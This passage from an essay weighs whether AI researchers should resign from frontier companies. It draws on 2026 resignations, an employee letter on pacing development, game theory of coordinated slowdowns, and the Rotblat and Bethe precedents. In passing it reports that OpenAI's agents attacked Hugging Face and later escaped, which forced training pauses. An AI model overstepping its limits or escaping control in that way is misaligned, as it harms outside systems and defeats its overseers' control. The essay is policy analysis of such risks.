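Other people have refused or left such work over harms easier to picture than extinction. In *More Senior AI Firm Staff Are Resigning, Issuing Warnings About Risks*, Low (2026) reposts a MarketWatch report about a week in February 2026 when several well-known people left AI companies.

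One of them was Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI after it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She doesn't think advertising is immoral, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she worried that advertisers could use this record to manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to prevent. Her objection meets the standard Forlini set for Coxon, because it identifies a particular decision that OpenAI could reverse.

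Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards research team, resigned in the same week but gave much less specific reasons. He told colleagues that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions. He planned to move back to Britain and "become invisible for a period of time". Two co-founders of xAI also left that week, but their reasons are unclear, so not every departure can be counted as a protest.

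Researchers at universities have similar doubts. In *Abstracted Away* (2026), the graduate students Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa describe how they began to doubt their work on making AI more capable. They had learned from news reports that armies were using computer vision, which lets machines interpret images, and from a research paper that work in this field is often used for surveillance. They feared that improving AI would make them complicit. When they asked senior researchers for advice, some encouraged them to build "ethical" versions of the same tools. The students thought this advice assumed that someone would build the tools anyway.

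Their position is close to Miriam's in Kutz's example, but they don't make her excuse that she only works in the lab. They write that the stress of pretending no harm was occurring eased only once they began to address their complicity. They stayed in AI research, but looked for other critical scholars and turned to studying the harms. Refusing can therefore mean changing one's subject within the same field.

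Their evidence comes from sixteen hours of recorded conversation among themselves, so we can't infer from it how many other researchers feel the same way. On Lepora and Goodin's account, these researchers' contribution to any particular act of surveillance would be small, because many other people have to make choices before a published method becomes a working system. That reasoning doesn't apply to Hitzig's former colleagues who build the advertising system.

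These objections matter to people who think talk of extinction is far-fetched, but they may matter less to people who take it seriously. A safety researcher who believes her work lowers the chance that everyone dies will probably think some advertisements are worth tolerating.

### What leaving achieves

When a gifted pretraining researcher leaves, her company may slow down a little, at least until it replaces her. But many people who leave one AI company go to another. Jan Leike, a safety researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 after a long disagreement with its leaders over priorities and now works at Anthropic. Coxon had also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before he gave up on both. An analyst quoted in the report that Low reposts thinks investors will respond to departures only if the quality of the models begins to decline or new regulations threaten profits.

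Coxon's departure had a much greater effect as a public signal. Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By 13 September they had 169 million views, which paddo puts at 28 times the number for Leike's resignation. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) describes a flood of messages inside the company. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reports that Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate for the US Senate, also took up the warning.

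It is harder to say how much of this attention Coxon caused. The attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed people. Nolan reports that two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay in favour of slowing down. Some of the attention would probably have come anyway, though perhaps later and with less force. Hubinger and Marks gave similar public warnings without resigning, but they were replying to someone who had resigned.

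Later resignations may not work as well as earlier ones, because journalists lose interest in a story they have told before. Each person can also resign from a company only once, so someone who expects to see worse things in a year might wait. But she may not see them, because companies tend to keep their most sensitive information for senior staff. There may also never be a single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders, so an employee who keeps waiting for better evidence could resign too late to make a difference.

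A person who leaves also loses her influence inside the company. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and probably had little influence to lose. The head of a safety team may have a great deal, but it is a poor reason to stay if she has changed no important decision in two years and keeps saving her objections for something bigger.

People who leave also change the balance of opinion among those who remain. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers think it should slow down. If 15 of them leave one at a time and the company replaces them with people who disagree, the share falls from 30 to 15 per cent. Each departure makes little difference, but together they leave fewer people to argue for caution. If all 30 threatened to resign on the same day, the company would have to choose between slowing down and losing nearly a third of its researchers. So someone who is ready to resign has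 good reason to ask first whether anyone would go with her, as long as she doesn't keep training models for years while she waits for an answer.

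## What the disagreement about AI work turns on

Coxon and Hubinger both think AI could kill everyone, yet Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Hubinger stayed. People in their position seem to disagree less about the danger than about whether AI companies could slow down together and whether one employee makes much difference to what her company does. Evidence could settle much of this, but there isn't much yet.

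### Which game the companies are playing

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but a company that slows down alone risks defeat. Both are also true of an assurance game such as the stag hunt, where a hunter who goes after the stag alone goes hungry. Which game the companies are in depends on whether a company that was sure its rivals had slowed down would race ahead, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or slow down too.

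The answer depends on how dangerous the company thinks racing is and how much it wants to win. Suppose there are two companies, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if both race, 15 per cent if one does and 5 per cent if neither does. A catastrophe is worth nothing to either company. If there isn't one, a company gets 60 for finishing level, 65 for pulling ahead and 40 for falling behind. Its expected payoffs are:

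| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 57 | 34 |
| **Company races** | 55 | 48 |

With pulling ahead worth 65, this is an assurance game, since the company does better by matching its rival. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma once pulling ahead is worth more than about 67. At 80, for example, racing against a slow rival yields 68. A company that sees no danger always does better by pulling ahead than by finishing level, so it faces a prisoner's dilemma however small the prize. One company may therefore be willing to slow down if its rival does, while the rival would use the chance to overtake it.

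A company's public statements are poor evidence of whether it wants to slow down with the others or hopes to overtake them once they have slowed down, because it would endorse a slower pace in either case. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed one within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. A company shows its intentions more clearly when it gives something up or lets outsiders check what it is doing.

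### What the letter asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*). By 2 August, the programmer Simon Willison was quoting a figure of 1,324.

The signatories say that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask only that the American government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They don't ask any company to slow down now, or promise to slow down themselves, but they want to be able to slow down later. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*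 that Peter Wildeford, a policy analyst who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause".

The letter therefore shows that many insiders want the option, but not that they would use it. Signing it wasn't very defiant either. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed the statement. Still, almost a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names, so some may have expected signing to harm them in some way.

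John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed the statement because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In an assurance game, such knowledge may be nearly all the players lack. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI was gloomier, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

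Some of the signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, don't need to persuade an employer. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. When people with that much authority ask the government for tools, either they are in a situation they can't escape alone or they are unwilling to accept the consequences of trying.

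### The racer who won't stop

Carlsmith answers appeals for joint restraint by saying that some competitors would go ahead whatever the others did. The competitor people usually have in mind is China. In *2028*, published in May 2026, Anthropic called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. Six months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the need to keep authoritarian states from building AI first.

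Critics reply that people who say this help to make it true. If American companies race because they expect China to, Chinese companies have a reason to speed up. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the story of a race reached American policy. Biden administration officials restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly because they believed that whoever built general AI first would gain irreversible dominance. Meanwhile, companies that sold AI to the armed forces won large contracts, including one worth $249 million for Scale in 2022.

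ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticizes the assumption that everything will be decided within about two years. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, but by May 2026 Anthropic was writing about 2028. A deadline that keeps moving is a weak reason to refuse to negotiate, though Amodei could be right about the danger of coming second even if he is wrong about the date.

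The objection about self-fulfilling beliefs works only if China is in something like an assurance game. If its government would race just as hard against a slow America as against a fast one, then the belief that China will race is true whether or not Americans hold it. It is hard to find out which is the case without offering a slowdown that both sides could check and seeing whether China accepts. Amodei mentions that in September 2026 the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a small step in that direction, though a government can want to hear about accidents without wanting to slow down.

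The claim that China won't pause is a good argument against a long halt by one country, but a poor one against a modest delay. If an American company is six months ahead of its Chinese competitors and works at half speed for six months, it is still three months ahead. Amodei himself argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and compares it to treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. Of the possible agreements with China, he thinks a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest, shared testing before release harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still.

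### A promise with a condition

A company that is afraid to slow down alone can promise to slow down on the condition that others do too. Suppose five companies each sign a promise to train no larger model for six months, and the promise takes effect only when all five have signed. If one refuses, the other four lose nothing, because they are still free to race. If four have signed, the fifth is choosing between all five racing and all five slowing down. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, every company prefers all five slowing down to all five racing, so the fifth should sign.

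But even after all five have signed, a company in a prisoner's dilemma gains by cheating, so the promise needs inspectors and penalties. In an assurance game, inspectors may be enough, because a company that knows the others are keeping their word wants to keep its own.

Requiring every signature also gives each company a veto. If each of five companies has an independent 90 per cent chance of signing, the chance that all five sign is 59 per cent. If four signatures are enough, the chance of getting them rises to 92 per cent, but then each company would like to be the one that keeps racing while the other four hold back.

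*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that set off the exchange on 12 September, first proposes that each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can verify any promise about pace. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. The next step is a joint limit on the speed of progress among companies in democratic countries. This requires the other companies to take part, and Amodei warned that some forms of it would be legally difficult.

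Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Amodei's essay and the approving replies from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, which would leave subscribers with worse products for their money. They don't object to companies asking for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. Their lead lawyer says that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between these companies govern its safety.

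Whatever the court decides, the suit shows that the legally safest way for a company to slow down is to do it alone, which is also the way companies fear most. American companies may generally slow down on their own, even if their rivals then do the same, but the law restricts agreements between rivals, including a promise to slow down if the others do. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one.

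Since then the companies have kept making similar promises, none of which depends on the others. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalising self-regulation. The accord calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and Amodei called it only "a start".

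*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Anthropic also began a trial of waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei had suggested a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. These figures come from *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, which adds that a few hours later OpenAI proposed two safety principles for the whole industry.

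Anthropic didn't make the delay conditional on what anyone else did, which suggests that it cares about more than winning. But a few weeks' delay is a small sacrifice, and some readers of the announcements suspected that both companies wanted everyone to slow down so that their own models would look better. A long delay by a company clearly in the lead would be much harder to explain that way.

Individual companies can slow down a little without waiting for an agreement. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace "until shared safety bars are established". This is sensible advice if the first company to slow down loses a little and others follow, but not if its rivals would use the time to overtake it.

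Employees could make conditional promises too. Three hundred researchers might each promise to stop working on pretraining if the other 299 did, and leave their names with someone they trust until the list was full, so that nobody would risk their job unless all the others had signed up. *Pacing the Frontier* gathered four times as many people but included no promises, so none of them can learn from it how many colleagues would stop work with them.

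### Warnings and accidents

People who stay often say they can change what their company does. The events of 2026 offer only limited support for this claim.

OpenAI stopped training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Altman said the breach had forced the pause. According to a New York Times report that Basu describes, executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier. The employees who gave those warnings might have helped to prevent the accident, but the company stopped only after it happened.

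The pause was also temporary. On 26 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped again and that the company was pausing training for a second time, so training must have resumed in between. Three days later, OpenAI launched a range of products designed to make AI more capable and independent. Insiders may have lengthened the pauses or made the restarts more careful. Outsiders can't tell, because companies rarely publish the advice they ignore or the plans they drop.

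A written commitment might help employees, since they can hold their company to it. OpenAI's policy is to halt development if a model reaches a "critical" level of risk, until it has better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts told Fortune the July incident may have crossed that line, but that the company hadn't confirmed whether it had. Such a commitment helps employees less when the company itself decides whether the condition has been met.

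Anthropic's experience is more discouraging. In 2023 it promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. It dropped the promise in February 2026, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping while competitors went ahead would help nobody. Anthropic employs many of the people who worry most about AI, but they didn't get the company to keep its promise. Some of them may not have wanted it to, because a company that stops alone ends up worse off in both kinds of game. Kaplan signed *Pacing the Frontier* five months later, which is consistent with his explanation. But the promise couldn't restrain Anthropic when restraint mattered most, because the company was willing to drop it when competition got fierce.

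In the same month, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to lift their limits on military use. Anthropic refused to allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their companies to do the same. They argued that the government was playing the companies off against one another, which could work only if none knew where the others stood. In effect, they were trying to turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Within days, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the contract kept similar limits, and it tightened the wording after people objected. The employees may have influenced the terms, but they didn't keep the companies united.

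Amodei describes a kind of influence that works better. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that candidates may name whatever will make them seem a good fit. He also objects more broadly that Anthropic draws other companies into the race for superintelligence as well as into a competition over safety.

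In Amodei's story, people have influence by refusing, since the rival company listens because it has lost a recruit. A researcher who turned down every AI company and told each one why could apply the same pressure, although a company may pay less attention to someone it never had a chance of hiring.

An employee can collect better evidence about her own case than anyone has about the industry. She could list the decisions she has tried to change in the past two years and what happened to each. If the embedded evaluators publish candid reports, outsiders may be able to compile a similar list for a whole company.

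### Rotblat and Bethe

Two physicists who worked on nuclear weapons faced a similar choice, and people on both sides of the dispute can find something to like in what they did.

Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because he was afraid that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 he had learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he left. No other scientist is commonly known to have left the project on moral grounds. Rotblat later recalled that some colleagues were too curious to stop before they knew whether the bomb would work, and that others feared for their careers. He had agreed not to discuss his reasons for leaving, and said instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland. The project carried on without him and tested a bomb in July 1945.

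Hans Bethe led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the Second World War. He at first refused to work on the hydrogen bomb, which he thought was a terrible weapon, but changed his mind after the Korean War began. He recalled thinking that somebody else would do the work if he didn't, and that at Los Alamos he might still be a force for disarmament. He also hoped the bomb would turn out to be impossible, but the United States tested one in 1952.

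Neither Rotblat nor Bethe stopped the weapon he opposed, but both had far more influence later. Rotblat helped found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and he and the conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Bethe advised presidents and argued for the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

Bethe is an imperfect precedent for staying at an AI company. He was already one of the most respected physicists in the country before he worked on the hydrogen bomb, so it is hard to say how much the work added to his influence, though it certainly helped to build the bomb. Rotblat is an imperfect precedent for leaving, because he left in silence and his departure came to matter through decades of later work. Coxon's departure drew attention at once because he was free to explain it.

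Rotblat is a better model in one respect, because he joined for a reason that could turn out to be false and left when it did. Many of his colleagues joined for the same reason but stayed when it no longer applied. An AI researcher who joined because a less careful company was about to take the lead has the same kind of reason, and can check from time to time whether it is still true.

### One researcher in a thousand

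If a researcher left an AI company, how much the company slowed down would depend on whether it could replace her and how much its progress relies on people. The second has become harder to judge. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code.

A simple model gives an idea of the sizes involved. Suppose a company has a thousand equally good researchers and a fixed amount of computing power, and that its pace is proportional to the number of researchers raised to some power *a*. If *a* were 1, halving the staff would halve the pace. If *a* were 0, people wouldn't matter. The table shows how much progress the company loses in a year if it replaces nobody, measured in time at its old pace:

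| Researchers who leave | *a* = 0.3 | *a* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| **100** | 11 days | 22 days |
| **500** | 69 days | 124 days |

Replacement makes a bigger difference to the comparison between one person and a group. The company might be able to fill four out of five vacancies when people leave one at a time, but only one in five when five hundred leave at once, because there aren't enough other specialists to hire. In that case, at the lower value of *a*, someone who leaves alone sets the company's progress back by about half an hour, while someone who leaves as one of the five hundred accounts for about two and a half hours.

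AI could push these numbers in either direction. If AI systems can do everything a researcher does, *a* falls towards zero and the company loses little when one leaves. But suppose a project used to take a researcher 100 hours, and AI now does 80 of them. With enough computing power, she can finish five times as many projects as before, so the company loses five times as many when she leaves if AI can't do the remaining 20 hours. We can't tell from Anthropic's figure which is happening, because writing code is only part of research. Someone still has to decide which experiments to run and whether to believe the results.

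A delay at one company may also make little difference to the rest of the world. If the second-best company is a month behind, people leaving the first can delay the frontier by at most a month, however many of them leave. This is another reason for people at different companies to act together.

Some people think a delay matters less once AI can do safety research much faster than humans can. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that AI systems need time for this work too, even if they do most of it. So a short delay could still be valuable, as long as someone uses it for safety.

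The companies can best estimate *a*, because they know what happened to their projects when people left. Outsiders would need a common measure of progress. According to 凤凰网, Pachocki has proposed one based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If companies published it regularly, we could see whether their progress slowed after a large group resigned, although a change in computing power at the same time would make the effect of the resignations harder to isolate.

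### Two trillion dollars

Anthropic warned investors in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports. At the hoped-for value of $2 trillion, an employee who owned a hundred-thousandth of the company would have $20 million in shares. If a long pause halved the company's value, she would lose $10 million.

Owning shares in an AI company probably affects some employees' judgement. But it doesn't seem to make them deny the danger, since senior employees presumably own the most shares and, by Marks's account, worry the most. If money does distort their thinking, it is more likely to affect beliefs that are harder to check, such as that the world is safer with their company in the race. The experiments with mice and money suggest that people easily accept convenient beliefs about what others would do.

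Companies have the same problem. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which removes one source of pressure. But it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who will expect a return as well.

People who leave can be biased too. Someone who has told millions of readers that her old employer is risking their lives would find it embarrassing to change her mind. A critic who earns a living from warning about AI companies has a financial interest, though usually one worth much less than $20 million.

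Colleagues can mislead each other even if nobody is greedy or dishonest. Imagine a hundred researchers who each estimate, honestly but imperfectly, how much good an AI company does. Suppose it does harm, with a true value of −1, and their estimates follow a bell curve around that value with a standard deviation of 2. About 31 of them will think the company does good. If those 31 join and the other 69 stay away, everyone inside will wrongly agree that the company makes the world better. If the true value were +1, about 31 people would stay outside and wrongly agree that nobody should work there. So a researcher inside or outside the company learns little from the agreement of others on her side. She would learn more from people who made up their minds before they chose a side, or who have changed sides since.

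She can also try her argument on a company she doesn't like. If she works at Anthropic because a careful person there can do more good than harm, an equally careful person could say the same about OpenAI or xAI. If she would tell that person to resign, she should be able to point to a difference between the companies that an outsider could check.
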